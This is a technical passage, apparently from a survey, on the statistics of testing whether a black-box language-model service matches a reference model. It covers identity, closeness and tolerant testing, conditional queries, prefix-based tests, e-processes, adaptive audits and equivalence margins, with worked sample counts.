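The repeat-count formula assumes that the tester has already chosen a test. For a single reply to a fixed probe, the best test has a gap equal to the total variation distance between the two reply distributions. At distance 0.1, that test requires 922 sessions to keep both errors below 1%. The test counts the replies that the substitute gives more often than the reference, but a tester who has never seen the substitute doesn't know which replies those are. Researchers in distribution testing, a field of statistics and computer science, study how many more samples such a tester needs.

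### Three versions of the question

Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018) set out the first two versions in *A Chasm Between Identity and Equivalence Testing with Conditional Queries*. In identity testing, the tester knows the reference's distribution completely and has samples from the black box. With high probability, the test must accept if the two distributions are equal and reject if their distance is at least ε. If the distance is strictly between 0 and ε, either answer counts as correct. Without this allowance, no finite number of samples would be enough, because the distance could be arbitrarily small.

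Closeness testing, which Acharya and colleagues call equivalence testing, is the same problem when the tester has only samples from both distributions. Tolerant testing allows the distributions to differ slightly. The test must accept if the distance between them is at most ε₁ and reject if it is at least some larger ε₂.

Relay customers encounter all three. A customer who can compute an open model's probabilities needs an identity test, and one who compares a relay with the official service needs a closeness test. If honest providers run the same model with slightly different settings, the customer needs a tolerant test.

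One approach is to estimate the black box's whole distribution and compare it with the reference. Estimating a distribution over k possible outputs to within a distance of 0.1 takes a number of samples proportional to k, as Narayanan (2020) notes in *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model*. Identity testing takes fewer samples, on the order of √k/ε².

### Why the square root appears

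Suppose the reference gives each of k replies equally often, while the substitute gives only a randomly chosen half of them, also equally often. The distance between the two is 1/2, but a tester can barely tell them apart before seeing a reply twice. Because the tester doesn't know which half the substitute uses, any list of distinct replies is as likely as any other on both systems. The tester therefore has to rely on how often replies repeat.

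Two replies from the reference match with probability 1/k, and two from the substitute with probability 2/k. A sample of m replies contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is about m²/(2k) for the reference and m²/k for the substitute. With a million possible replies, a sample of 100 gives 0.005 and 0.01 expected matches, so the tester will almost certainly see no repeats from either system. A sample of 5,000 gives 12.5 and 25. Repeats start to appear when m is near √k, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday.

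Detecting smaller differences adds the factor 1/ε². Suppose the substitute gives half the replies with probability (1 + 2ε)/k each and the other half with probability (1 − 2ε)/k each, which puts it at distance ε from the reference. Two of its replies coincide with probability (1 + 4ε²)/k, so the expected number of extra coincidences among m replies is about 2ε²m²/k. The tester must distinguish this excess from the random variation in the count, which is about m/√(2k). The excess is larger than the variation once m is of order √k/ε².

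For k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this expression gives about 3,200 samples. These contain about 5,000 coinciding pairs if they come from the reference and 5,200 if they come from the substitute, with a standard deviation of 70 to 80. A tester who sets the threshold at 5,100 pairs will reject the reference roughly one time in ten and accept the substitute about as often. *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2018) notes that reducing the error probability to δ multiplies the number of samples by at most a constant times ln(1/δ).

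The uniform distribution is among the hardest references to test against. Acharya and colleagues report that order √k/ε² samples are enough for any known reference distribution with k possible outputs, and that no method can improve on this order in general.

A language model has far more than 1,000 possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it can produce 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different ten-token answers. For ε = 0.1, the expression gives about 3 × 10²⁵ samples, which would take about a billion years to collect at a billion answers per second.

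This is a worst-case figure, and many real probes need fewer samples. If the reference always gives the same answer, a single different reply is enough to reveal a substitute, however large the vocabulary. In *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025) credit Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant with the general idea that the number of samples needed depends on the particular reference and not only on k. The kernel and rank tests that auditors run on real services need fewer samples for a different reason. They convert each reply into similarity scores or a rank, so they mainly detect differences that change those numbers.

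### When the reference is known only through samples

For closeness testing, the required number of samples is of the order of the larger of

k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε².

With ε = 0.1, the second expression is larger up to k = 10,000, so a customer with 1,000 possible replies needs about as many samples as in identity testing, but has to sample both systems. Above 10,000, the first expression is larger, and for ten-token answers it gives about 5 × 10³² samples.

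The tester no longer knows how many repeats to expect, and so needs more samples. Most repeats may come from fairly common replies that have the same probability on both systems. Those repeats can hide the few that come from rare replies, where the systems differ.

### Why allowing small differences costs more

Identity testing checks whether the two distributions are exactly equal, which customers seldom want to know. Numerical noise in deployed models is enough to make two genuine copies differ slightly, and with enough samples an identity test may reject one of them. Narayanan argues for tolerant testing on these grounds, since its guarantees remain meaningful when the tester already knows that the distributions are not exactly equal.

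In the version Narayanan studies, the tester estimates the distance to within ε. An estimate within 0.04 is enough to separate systems at distance 0.01 or less from systems at distance 0.1 or more. Estimating the distance takes on the order of k/(ε² log k) samples, only slightly fewer than learning the whole distribution takes.

| Question, with ε = 0.1 | Order of samples | 1,000 replies | Ten-token answers |
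|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | √k/ε² | 3,200 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Closeness | larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² | 3,200 | 5 × 10³² |
| Tolerant identity | k/(ε² log k) | 14,500 | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

These values omit constant factors, and the last row uses natural logarithms.

Counting repeats no longer works because a harmless difference can produce as many repeats as a harmful one. In the earlier example of a uniform reference with 1,000 replies, the substitute at distance 0.1 raised the chance that two replies coincide by 4%. A system that gives one reply with probability 0.0073 instead of 0.001, and is otherwise uniform, raises that chance by the same 4%, although its distance from the reference is only about 0.006. The number of repeats depends on the squares of the differences in probability, while total variation distance adds up the differences themselves, so a few large differences affect the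 count more than they affect the distance.

In this example the tester could notice the one overused reply and allow for it. When k is much larger, the extra probability can be spread over many replies, each still too rare to stand out. To measure the distance, the tester then has to estimate roughly how far most replies are from their correct probabilities, so most of them have to appear in the sample. Known methods reduce the number of samples needed only by the factor of log k.

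### Choosing which outputs to compare

All these sample counts apply when the tester takes whatever reply the system gives. In a conditional query, the tester instead names a set S of outputs and receives a sample restricted to that set, so output i in S appears with probability P(i)/P(S).

Falahatgar and colleagues show why this helps, using a uniform reference and a substitute that favours half of the outputs. If the tester restricts both systems to one favoured and one unfavoured output, the reference gives each with probability 1/2, while the substitute gives the favoured one with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is the total variation distance. The tester is then comparing a fair coin with a biased one, and the bias does not depend on k.

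The tester doesn't know which outputs the substitute favours, but a random pair is mixed more than half the time, so seven random pairs include a mixed one with over 99% probability. For ε = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,449 queries per pair to keep the total probability of a false alarm and the probability of a miss each below 1%. The total is 10,143 queries, whether there are a thousand possible outputs or 10⁴⁷.

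Comparing random pairs of outputs can fail for other references. Suppose the two distributions differ only on two outputs, the first with probability ε in the reference and 0 in the black box, and the second with 0 in the reference and ε in the black box. A random pair would almost certainly miss both. If the tester instead draws outputs from the reference, each draw finds the first one with probability ε. Falahatgar and colleagues then compare the drawn output with sets of other outputs that have about the same total probability under the reference. The tester can build these sets because it knows the reference.

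With these ideas they solve identity testing in about 1/ε² conditional queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/ε, for every reference and every k. For ε = 0.1 that is on the order of 100 queries, whereas ordinary sampling might need 10²⁵ samples. Narayanan's method for tolerant identity testing uses about 1/ε⁴ queries, also independent of k.

Closeness testing differs because the tester cannot look up the reference's probabilities to assemble a comparison set of the right size. Falahatgar and colleagues give a method that uses about (log log k)/ε⁵ queries. Acharya and colleagues prove that any tester that separates equal distributions from distributions at distance at least 1/4, and is right at least two thirds of the time, must make at least order √(log log k) conditional queries, even if it chooses them adaptively. The number of queries therefore cannot be the same for every k, but this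 growth is extremely slow. For ten-token answers, √(log log k) is between 2 and 3, so in practice the factor 1/ε⁵, which is 100,000 for ε = 0.1, matters far more.

Identity testing takes a constant number of queries only if the tester can choose the sets adaptively. Acharya and colleagues show that a tester who fixes all the sets in advance needs at least order log k queries, even when the reference is uniform. The number also depends on which sets are permitted. Narayanan proves that a tester who can only restrict the output to pairs, or leave it unrestricted, needs about √(log k)/ε² queries, or roughly 1,000 for ten-token answers.

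### Conditioning on part of a sequence

Ordinary text services don't let a tester restrict answers to two complete replies of the tester's choice. A more natural restriction fixes some parts of the output and leaves the rest free. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty, 2018) studies outputs with n coordinates, such as the tokens of a reply, and lets the tester restrict each coordinate to a chosen set of values.

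They solve identity testing in about n³/ε³ such queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and prove that at least order n^(1/4) are necessary. For ten-token answers and ε = 0.1, n³/ε³ is a million. It grows with the cube of the answer's length, while the number of possible answers grows exponentially.

Language models write from left to right, so the easiest condition to impose is a fixed beginning. Let P be the reference's distribution over sequences of n tokens and Q the black box's. For a prefix w of i − 1 tokens, let dᵢ(w) be the total variation distance between the two systems' distributions for the next token. The central step in Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty's method is an inequality:

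distance(P, Q) ≤ Σᵢ E[dᵢ(w)],

where the sum runs over the n positions and each average is over prefixes that the reference writes.

They prove the bound with algebra, but it also follows from imagining that the two systems generate a sequence together. The reference generates the first i tokens and the black box generates the rest, so the whole sequence comes from the black box when i = 0 and from the reference when i = n. The arrangements for i − 1 and i differ only in which system generates token i, since in both the reference generates every token before it and the black box every token after it. This difference changes the distribution of the whole sequence by at most the average of dᵢ(w), because continuing two texts by the same rule can't make them easier to tell apart. Going from i = 0 to i = n takes n such changes, so the total distance is at most the sum of these averages.

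If the distance between P and Q is at least ε, the n averages add up to at least ε, so at least one of them is ε/n or more. The tester doesn't need to identify this position, because choosing a position at random and then a prefix from the reference also gives an average next-token distance of at least ε/n. For ten-token answers and ε = 0.1, that average is at least 0.01.

An average difference of 0.01 can be spread across prefixes in different ways. If the next-token distributions differ by 0.01 after every prefix, the tester can use a single prefix and run an ordinary identity test over the 50,000 possible next tokens, which takes about √50,000/0.01², or 2.2 million, samples. At the other extreme, the two systems might choose from entirely different tokens after 1% of prefixes and agree after all the others. One sample per prefix is then enough, and 459 prefixes give a 99% chance of including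 one where the systems differ. By the same count, cases in between need a few million samples at most. A tester who doesn't know which case applies has to allow for all of them, which multiplies the number of samples by a moderate factor but keeps it far below 10²⁵.

### What the interface must permit

To use this method, the tester needs prefixes generated by the reference model, obtained either from its weights or from samples. The black box must accept such a prefix as the start of its own reply and continue from there, with fresh randomness each time. If the tester pastes the prefix into the user's message instead, the model will reply to the text rather than continue it. The prefix must also reach the black box as the same tokens the reference generated, since a model may divide the same text into tokens in more than one way.

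If the tester can restrict the next token to a chosen set, the identity test after one prefix takes about 1/0.01², or 10,000, queries instead of 2.2 million. If the interface truthfully reports the probabilities of all next tokens, the tester can compare them directly. At least 1% of the prefixes must show some difference, so 459 prefixes are enough for a 99% chance of finding one, if the difference is larger than numerical noise.

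If the interface doesn't accept prefixes, the tester can only start new sessions until the black box generates the right one by chance. For a prefix with a probability of one in a million, this takes an average of a million sessions per usable sample.

A supplied prefix, like a replayed transcript, works only if the transcript is the system's whole state. The relay secretly tosses a coin to choose between two models, and after it answers "yes" itself, its next answer is also "yes" with probability 0.82. If the tester instead opens a new session and supplies the first "yes" as a prefix, the relay tosses a new coin independently of the prefix, and the probability is 0.5.

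The inequality also covers conversations. Each reply counts as one position, and the tester may choose each probe based on the transcript so far. If the tester has an advantage of Δ over q turns, at some turn the two reply distributions differ by at least Δ/q, averaged over transcripts of sessions with the reference. The average covers only the probes that this tester sends, so it can miss a difference behind a hidden trigger.

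Differences that accumulate across tokens make a tolerance harder to choose. Suppose each token is one of two words, which the reference picks with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the black box with 0.51 and 0.49. The next-token distance is 0.01, which a customer might consider harmless. Over replies of 1,000 tokens, the distance between the two systems is about 0.25. The black box would therefore fail a test that tolerates a distance of 0.1 per reply but pass one that tolerates 0.01 per token.

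### Strings of any length

So far every output has had a fixed length. A system that can stop at any length has infinitely many possible outputs, so a bound that depends on k gives no finite answer. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* addresses this case. A stochastic language is a probability distribution over strings. The reference must be describable by a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a numerical weight on each step. Multiplying the weights along each path that produces a string, then adding the products, gives the string's probability.

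For such references, long strings are exponentially rare. The tester picks a length θ such that the reference produces longer strings with probability below ε/3, discards all samples longer than θ, and runs a tolerant test on the rest. If there are k strings of length at most θ, the tester needs on the order of √k/ε² + k/log k samples, up to logarithmic factors. The distance in this work is twice the total variation distance.

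The number of samples depends heavily on how quickly the strings end. With a two-symbol alphabet and ε = 0.3, if the reference stops with probability 1/2 after each symbol, a length of θ = 4 is enough. There are 30 strings up to that length, and the expression gives about 70 samples. If the reference stops with probability 1/100, so that the average string has 100 symbols, θ must be 230, and the expression gives about 2 × 10⁶⁷ samples. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method is practical only for small alphabets and strings that end quickly.

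*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same authors, applies the idea to language models. It describes how to approximate a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a weighted automaton that can then serve as the reference. This version of the identity test also rejects if more than ε/3 of the samples are longer than θ. It needs on the order of √k/ε² + (k/log k) × ln(1/δ) samples for a chosen error probability δ.

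The theorems in both papers state that the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above. No test with a fixed number of samples can guarantee this, because a system just below the threshold and another just above it can produce almost identical samples. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues in its proof sketch that if the total distance is below ε and long strings contribute little, the distance on short strings must be below ε/3. That doesn't follow, since two systems could differ by 0.9ε on short strings alone. The 2025 paper describes its algorithm more cautiously, guaranteeing rejection only above 5ε/3. The tolerant test inside the algorithm guarantees acceptance only if the distance on short strings is at most ε/3.

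Neither difficulty changes the main lesson for text. Real services limit the length of a reply, so the number of possible replies is finite anyway, but it still grows exponentially with the limit. The 2026 paper does not test the method on real transformers, and it identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle.

### Help from an untrusted provider

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) examines whether a tester can save samples by making the provider do some of the work. It considers a simpler question than whether two models match. The provider, who may lie, claims that a fixed model has a certain average score, such as 80% correct, on inputs from some population. An auditor wants to accept the claim if it is close to the truth and reject it if it is further off by a gap g.

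In the simplest version of their protocol, the auditor sends a random sample of inputs to the provider, which runs the model on all of them and returns every score. The auditor checks that the average agrees with the claim, then runs the model on a few of the inputs to check the reported scores. If the claim is false but the reported average supports it, more than a fraction g/4 of the reported scores must be wrong, unless the sample was unrepresentative. A modest number of random checks will find one of these wrong scores.

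For g = 0.01 and errors of at most 2%, their formula gives 423,866 inputs, of which the auditor needs to run the model on only about 1,840. In general, the provider's help reduces the auditor's model runs from order 1/g² to order 1/g, but the auditor still has to collect order 1/g² fresh inputs.

Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this, however many rounds of questions it uses, unless the scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the claim is true for one population and false for another. When the auditor samples from the second, a dishonest provider can behave exactly as an honest one would with the first. The provider's answers then contain no evidence about which population is real, so the auditor has to learn this from the inputs. This is equivalent to telling two coins apart, which takes the usual 1/g² samples.

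The exception near 0 and 1 resembles the earlier case of a reference that never passes a test. If the claimed error rate is exactly zero, the auditor can reject at the first error, so about ln(1/δ)/g inputs are enough, or 461 for g = δ = 0.01. Order 1/g inputs are also enough if a public program generates them from random numbers that the auditor can choose. The result then applies to these artificial inputs, which may not resemble what real users send.

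A relay customer can use such a protocol to check a claim about accuracy or the rate of harmful replies. But two different models can have the same average score, so a verified score doesn't identify the model. The protocol also assumes that the model stays fixed throughout, so its guarantee doesn't cover a provider who can change the model after seeing the auditor's inputs.

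## Reaching a chosen confidence while choosing probes and when to stop

Every sample count so far is fixed before the first probe. A relay customer who pays for each query would rather check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because every check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Checks on a growing record overlap, so the probability rises more slowly, but *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who keeps checking the p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

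Companies often use one language model to score another's output, and they need to notice if the scoring model changes. The check that Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes as standard in industry recalculates a 5%-level test on the most recent scores whenever a new one arrives. In Li's experiments, this check raised an alarm on 75% of streams from one dataset and 67% from another even when nothing had changed. When the scoring model did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second. An e-process with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10% raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

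### Multiplying likelihood ratios

E-processes grew out of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a probe with probability 0.5, and a known substitute does so with probability 0.6. The tester starts a running product at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by the answer's probability under the substitute divided by its probability under the reference. A "yes" multiplies the product by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a "no" by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The tester declares a difference when the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

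The product is also the wealth of a gambler who bets on the black box's answers at odds that are fair for the reference. The reference answers "yes" half the time, so a winning stake doubles. If the gambler puts 60 cents of each dollar on "yes" and 40 cents on "no", each dollar becomes $1.20 after a "yes" and $0.80 after a "no". If the black box matches the reference, the gambler's expected wealth doesn't change, since 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.

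To see why 1/α is the right threshold, suppose the tester stops when the product reaches 100 or after n answers, whichever comes first. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop changes the expected wealth, so the expected final product is 1. The product is never negative, and it is at least 100 in every run that reached the threshold. The probability of such a run, multiplied by 100, therefore can't exceed 1. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. The general result is Ville's inequality:

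P(the product ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α when the black box matches the reference.

An e-process is any non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 whenever the tester stops. Ville's inequality applies to every e-process. In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) use e-processes to check text one token at a time for hidden statistical marks. They note that a tester can use any stopping rule, such as giving up after 1,000 tokens or when the evidence falls below 0.1.

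Wald's full test also has a lower threshold. If the tester decides for the reference when the product falls to 0.01, the same argument with the roles reversed shows that the substitute will lead to this decision at most 1% of the time. But the decision rules out only that substitute. A black box that says "yes" 55% of the time is about equally likely to reach either threshold.

### Choosing each probe from the transcript

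In a multi-turn session, the tester uses the two systems' next-response distributions. After transcript h and probe x, reply y multiplies the product by Q(y | h, x)/P(y | h, x), where P is the reference and Q the substitute. If the black box is the reference, the expected multiplier is

Σ P(y | h, x) × Q(y | h, x)/P(y | h, x) = Σ Q(y | h, x) ≤ 1,

where the sum covers the replies that the reference can give. This holds for every probe, so it also holds for a probe that the tester chose by reading h. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses the same calculation for a tester who decides each time which of several sources to sample next. The replies don't need to be independent either, because the reference's probabilities already take the transcript into account.

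The tester's freedom has limits, and several tempting shortcuts break the bound:

- **Choosing Q after reading the reply.** A tester who always claims to have expected the reply that came doubles the product every time in the yes-or-no example. It passes 100 after seven answers, whatever they are.
- **Discarding replies after reading them.** If the tester drops every "no", 26 "yes" answers bring the product above 100. The reference supplies that many in about 52 queries.
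- **Starting again from 1 after a bad run.** Each new start has its own chance of a false alarm. Running several products and reporting the largest causes the same problem. Averaging them with weights chosen beforehand is safe, because the average also has an expected value of at most 1.
- **Using the wrong probabilities for the reference.** If the reference really says "yes" 52% of the time and the tester assumes 50%, the false-alarm rate in this example rises from 1% to about 6%.

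Honest providers' settings and numerical noise can also cause the last problem. To address this, *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) widens the null hypothesis to include every distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the reference. For a finite set of outputs, it constructs an e-process that keeps the false-alarm bound for all of these distributions and is certain to eventually detect any other distribution.

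### How many answers a test takes

If the black box is the substitute, the logarithm of the product grows on average by the same amount with each answer. That amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)).

The tester stops when the logarithm reaches ln(1/α), so the average number of answers is about ln(1/α)/D(Q‖P). If the reference model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the substitute 60%, the divergence is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.0201. At α = 0.01, the test then takes about 4.605/0.0201, or 229, answers. If the substitute answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.368 and the test takes about 13 answers.

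These figures assume the product ends at exactly 100, but it usually overshoots. In the first case it ends between 100 and 120, which adds at most about nine answers to the average.

The earlier formula gave 922 sessions for the same gap, but a fixed test designed for these two probabilities needs only about 530 to keep both error rates at 1%. Most of the remaining saving comes from runs in which strong evidence appears early. Unlucky runs can need many more than 229 answers.

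No other method can do much better. *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* (Shekhar, 2025) cites earlier proofs that any test with false-alarm rate α that is certain to eventually detect the substitute needs at least ln(1/α)/D(Q‖P) answers on average. For small gaps near one half, D(Q‖P) is about 2A², so this minimum grows with 1/A², as the fixed count did.

### Choosing the most informative probe

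The same formula shows which probe to send. For example, the reference might answer "yes" half the time to each of two probes, while the substitute answers "yes" 60% of the time to the first and 90% of the time to the second. One answer to the second probe then carries as much evidence, on average, as 18 answers to the first.

With several possible substitutes, the best probe depends on which of them is behind the interface. Herman Chernoff proposed a rule for this in 1959. The tester finds the hypothesis that best fits the answers so far, then chooses the next probe as if that hypothesis were true. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) writes the choice as

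max over probes of min over rivals of D(current best hypothesis ‖ rival).

The rule uses the smallest divergence because the test can't end until the tester has excluded the most stubborn rival. Suppose there are two possible substitutes, with these probabilities of a "yes":

| Probe | Reference | Substitute 1 | Substitute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the answers point to substitute 1, the tester mainly has to rule out the reference, so it sends probe a and needs about 13 answers. If they point to the reference, the tester has to rule out both substitutes, and sending only a would never rule out substitute 2. When the tester alternates between a and b, each answer provides 0.51 units of evidence against one substitute or the other, so it needs about nine answers to each probe, or 18 in total.

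In this case a mixture of probes works best. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes Chernoff's theory as a game in which the tester picks the mixture and an opponent picks the rival that is hardest to exclude. The value of the game is the rate at which evidence accumulates under the best mixture. Chernoff proved that, as the permitted error shrinks, no procedure can use fewer answers than this rate implies.

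The rule can miss a good session if the tester applies it one turn at a time. In the ticket example, the divergence at the first turn is zero whatever the tester sends, but the tester needs the reply from that turn to expose the difference at the second. The tester should therefore compare plans for whole sessions, using the divergence between the finished transcripts.

### When the substitute is unknown

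A relay customer rarely knows Q. A wrong guess can't raise the false-alarm rate, because the bound holds for any Q chosen beforehand, but it can make the test need more answers or miss the difference. If the tester assumes 0.6 and the black box says "yes" 90% of the time, the test takes about 32 answers instead of 13. If the tester assumes 0.9 and the true rate is 0.6, the product tends to shrink and will probably never reach 100.

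One remedy is to split the initial stake, with half on 0.6 and half on 0.9. The better of the two products then has to reach 200 instead of 100, and the test takes about 263 answers if the true value is 0.6 and about 14 if it is 0.9.

The tester can also learn the bet during the test. After n answers, of which k were "yes", the tester estimates the probability of another "yes" as (k + 1)/(n + 2) and bets accordingly. These bets are valid because each uses only earlier answers. The first estimate is 1/2, so the first answer leaves the product unchanged. After one "yes" the estimate is 2/3, so a second "yes" multiplies the product by 4/3 and a "no" multiplies it by 2/3. The product reaches 100 after about 365 answers if 60% of them are "yes", and after fewer than 20 if 90% are. The same bets would detect a black box that answers "yes" too rarely.

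Universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020, covers null hypotheses that contain many distributions, such as all the legitimate configurations of one model. The tester multiplies the probabilities that the learned bets gave to the answers, then divides by the highest probability that any allowed configuration gives to the whole record. The configuration actually running can't give the record a higher probability than this maximum, so the result is never larger than a valid product against that configuration alone. Shekhar proves that for finite sets of outputs, a test of this form reaches the best possible average number of answers as α approaches zero.

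For long replies, the tester can bet on a score instead of on the text. If f(y) is a score between 0 and 1 whose average under the reference is μ, the multiplier is

1 + λ(f(y) − μ),

where the tester sets λ before seeing the reply and keeps it small enough that the multiplier can't be negative. Its expected value under the reference is exactly 1. With f = 1 for "yes", f = 0 for "no", μ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, it gives the original factors of 1.2 and 0.8.

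### When the reference is known only through samples

A customer who can only query the official service doesn't know μ. They can run the same session plan on both services and replace μ with the official transcript's score, f(y′). If the systems match, the two scores have the same average, so the expected multiplier is still 1. The test is slower because the official score is also random. For "yes" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the best λ is 0.2 and the test takes about 457 pairs of answers, or 914 queries.

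Storing a set of reference replies and reusing it would require fewer queries to the reference model. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates μ from such a calibration set. The tester may change the score f as new data arrive, but must not use the calibration set to choose it. Otherwise the tester could pick a score on which the stored replies happen to be unusual.

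This method has a weaker guarantee. If the stored replies average 0.45 when the true mean is 0.5, bets on a higher score make money even when nothing is wrong, and further testing makes a false alarm more likely. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit of many stored replies, although 30 were enough in the experiments. It also bounds only the average time until a false alarm, which is at least 100 observations at α = 0.01. This is much weaker than a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

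### An adaptive audit

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use e-processes to search for a system's weak points. Their auditor compares the system with a performance threshold q, not with a reference model. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the population and on which the system scores below q on average. The auditor picks a group based on earlier results, draws a random case from it, scores the reply and updates the product.

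If q is 0.85 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.60, a wrong answer multiplies the product by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a right answer by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. At α = 0.05, the auditor reports a failure mode when the product reaches 20. If every group meets the threshold, the expected multiplier is at most 1 whichever group the auditor picks.

They compare four versions of this test. The bet can be fixed or learned, and the auditor can stake everything at the first case or spread the stake over many possible starting points. Spreading it helps when the auditor takes a while to find the failure mode, because early losses then affect only part of the stake.

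A second e-process decides whether the system has passed. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will have permanently settled on a failure mode by observation m. No valid test can reject this hypothesis before observation m with power greater than its false-alarm rate, because a strategy that is about to settle on a failure mode may be indistinguishable from one that never will. A pass therefore shows only that this strategy did not settle on a failure mode. It is evidence about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find a failure mode if one existed.

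In the main experiment, the auditors tested simulated systems, some of which had a failure mode in chemistry, on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset. An adaptive auditor trained small neural networks on the results so far to predict which questions the system would get wrong. Each audit could use up to 250 cases, with 100 runs per setting. Among the adaptive methods, learned bets with a spread stake found failure modes most often. An auditor who knew where the failure mode was needed about 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance often passed systems that had a failure mode. No method reported a failure mode in a system that had none.

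The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% in individual categories. With a threshold of 83%, learned bets with a spread stake again had the highest power of the adaptive methods. The auditor wasn't given the system's accuracy in each category, but it learned to sample the less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84).

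The guarantee holds only if the auditor draws at random from a sufficiently large group. In the GPQA experiment, the auditor instead chose the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This was harmless because, in the setting without a failure mode, every question's simulated accuracy met the threshold. A real system that is 90% accurate in every large group still gets individual questions wrong, and an auditor who learned to pick those out could report a failure mode that doesn't exist.

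A relay customer could search for a mismatch in the same way by setting q to the reference's success rate on each category of probe.

### Supporting the claim of a match

*Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints* (2026) defines a power-one test as one that stops with probability at most α if the null hypothesis is true and with probability 1 if it is false. If the null hypothesis is that the systems match, such a test usually runs forever when they do match. To support a claim that they match, the tester has to start from the null hypothesis that they differ and find enough evidence to reject it.

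The tester can't rule out arbitrarily small differences, so they choose an equivalence margin Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. If the reference outputs "yes" with probability 0.5 and Δ is 0.1, the tester runs two tests on the same answers, one against the hypothesis that the black box's probability is at least 0.6 and the other against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.4. If the tester rejects both hypotheses, they declare a match to within 0.1. Each test can use the full false-alarm rate α, because at most one hypothesis is true and a false declaration requires rejecting that one.

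If the black box's true probability of answering "yes" is 0.5, each test takes about 226 answers on average at α = 0.01, and completing both takes somewhat longer. With a margin of 0.01, each test takes about 23,000 answers. More answers are also needed to show that a black box is within the margin when it is close to the edge. At a true probability of 0.55, even the best bet needs about 895 answers to exclude 0.6.

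In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) argue that testers can rarely justify a particular margin Δ. They prefer to report the smallest margin the data support, which is an upper confidence limit on the difference. For example, suppose the reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, and the system answers "yes" to 520 of 1,000 queries. Hoeffding's inequality puts the system's true probability within 0.052 of 0.52 with 99% confidence, so the tester can report a difference of at most 0.072.

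Critics object that this abandons proper testing. Campbell and Gustafson point out that the data reject the reported margin by construction. Ng calculates that an identical repeat of the experiment would reject it only half the time, and calls the practice exploratory. Koobs and Koning reply that the reported margin should be judged by its usefulness for decisions. If the harm from a mismatch grows with its size, the harm at the reported margin is an upper limit on the true harm, with probability at least 1 − α. They accept that a fixed margin is enough when the decision depends on one particular value. For example, a customer whose contract permits a deviation of 0.05 should use 0.05. Without an agreed tolerance, reporting the margin is more informative than a pass or fail at an arbitrary value.

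A tester who calculates ordinary margins at many confidence levels and picks the most attractive one after seeing the results loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning avoid this by calculating an e-value, the evidence from an e-process at a single time, against each possible margin. The tester can then see the results at every level before choosing one. The guarantee now holds on average, meaning that the probability of error divided by the error rate allowed by the chosen level is at most 1 in expectation. Auditors can also combine results by multiplying the e-values from independent audits or averaging those from overlapping ones.

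They also give sequential versions, so a tester can watch the margin shrink and stop when it is small enough. But each margin applies only to the probe or mixture of probes that produced the answers. To claim a match within 0.1 on each of 1,000 probes, the tester would have to reject larger differences on every probe, which takes at least 226,000 answers on average in the example above.

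## Audits of language-model services

Some language-model services report the probabilities of a few likely next tokens along with the text of a reply. When Cai and colleagues compared eleven providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek reported the 20 most likely tokens at each position, Google's Vertex AI reported five, and Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock reported none. Several large providers also let users bias the choice of tokens, but removed or restricted this setting after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full next-token probabilities.

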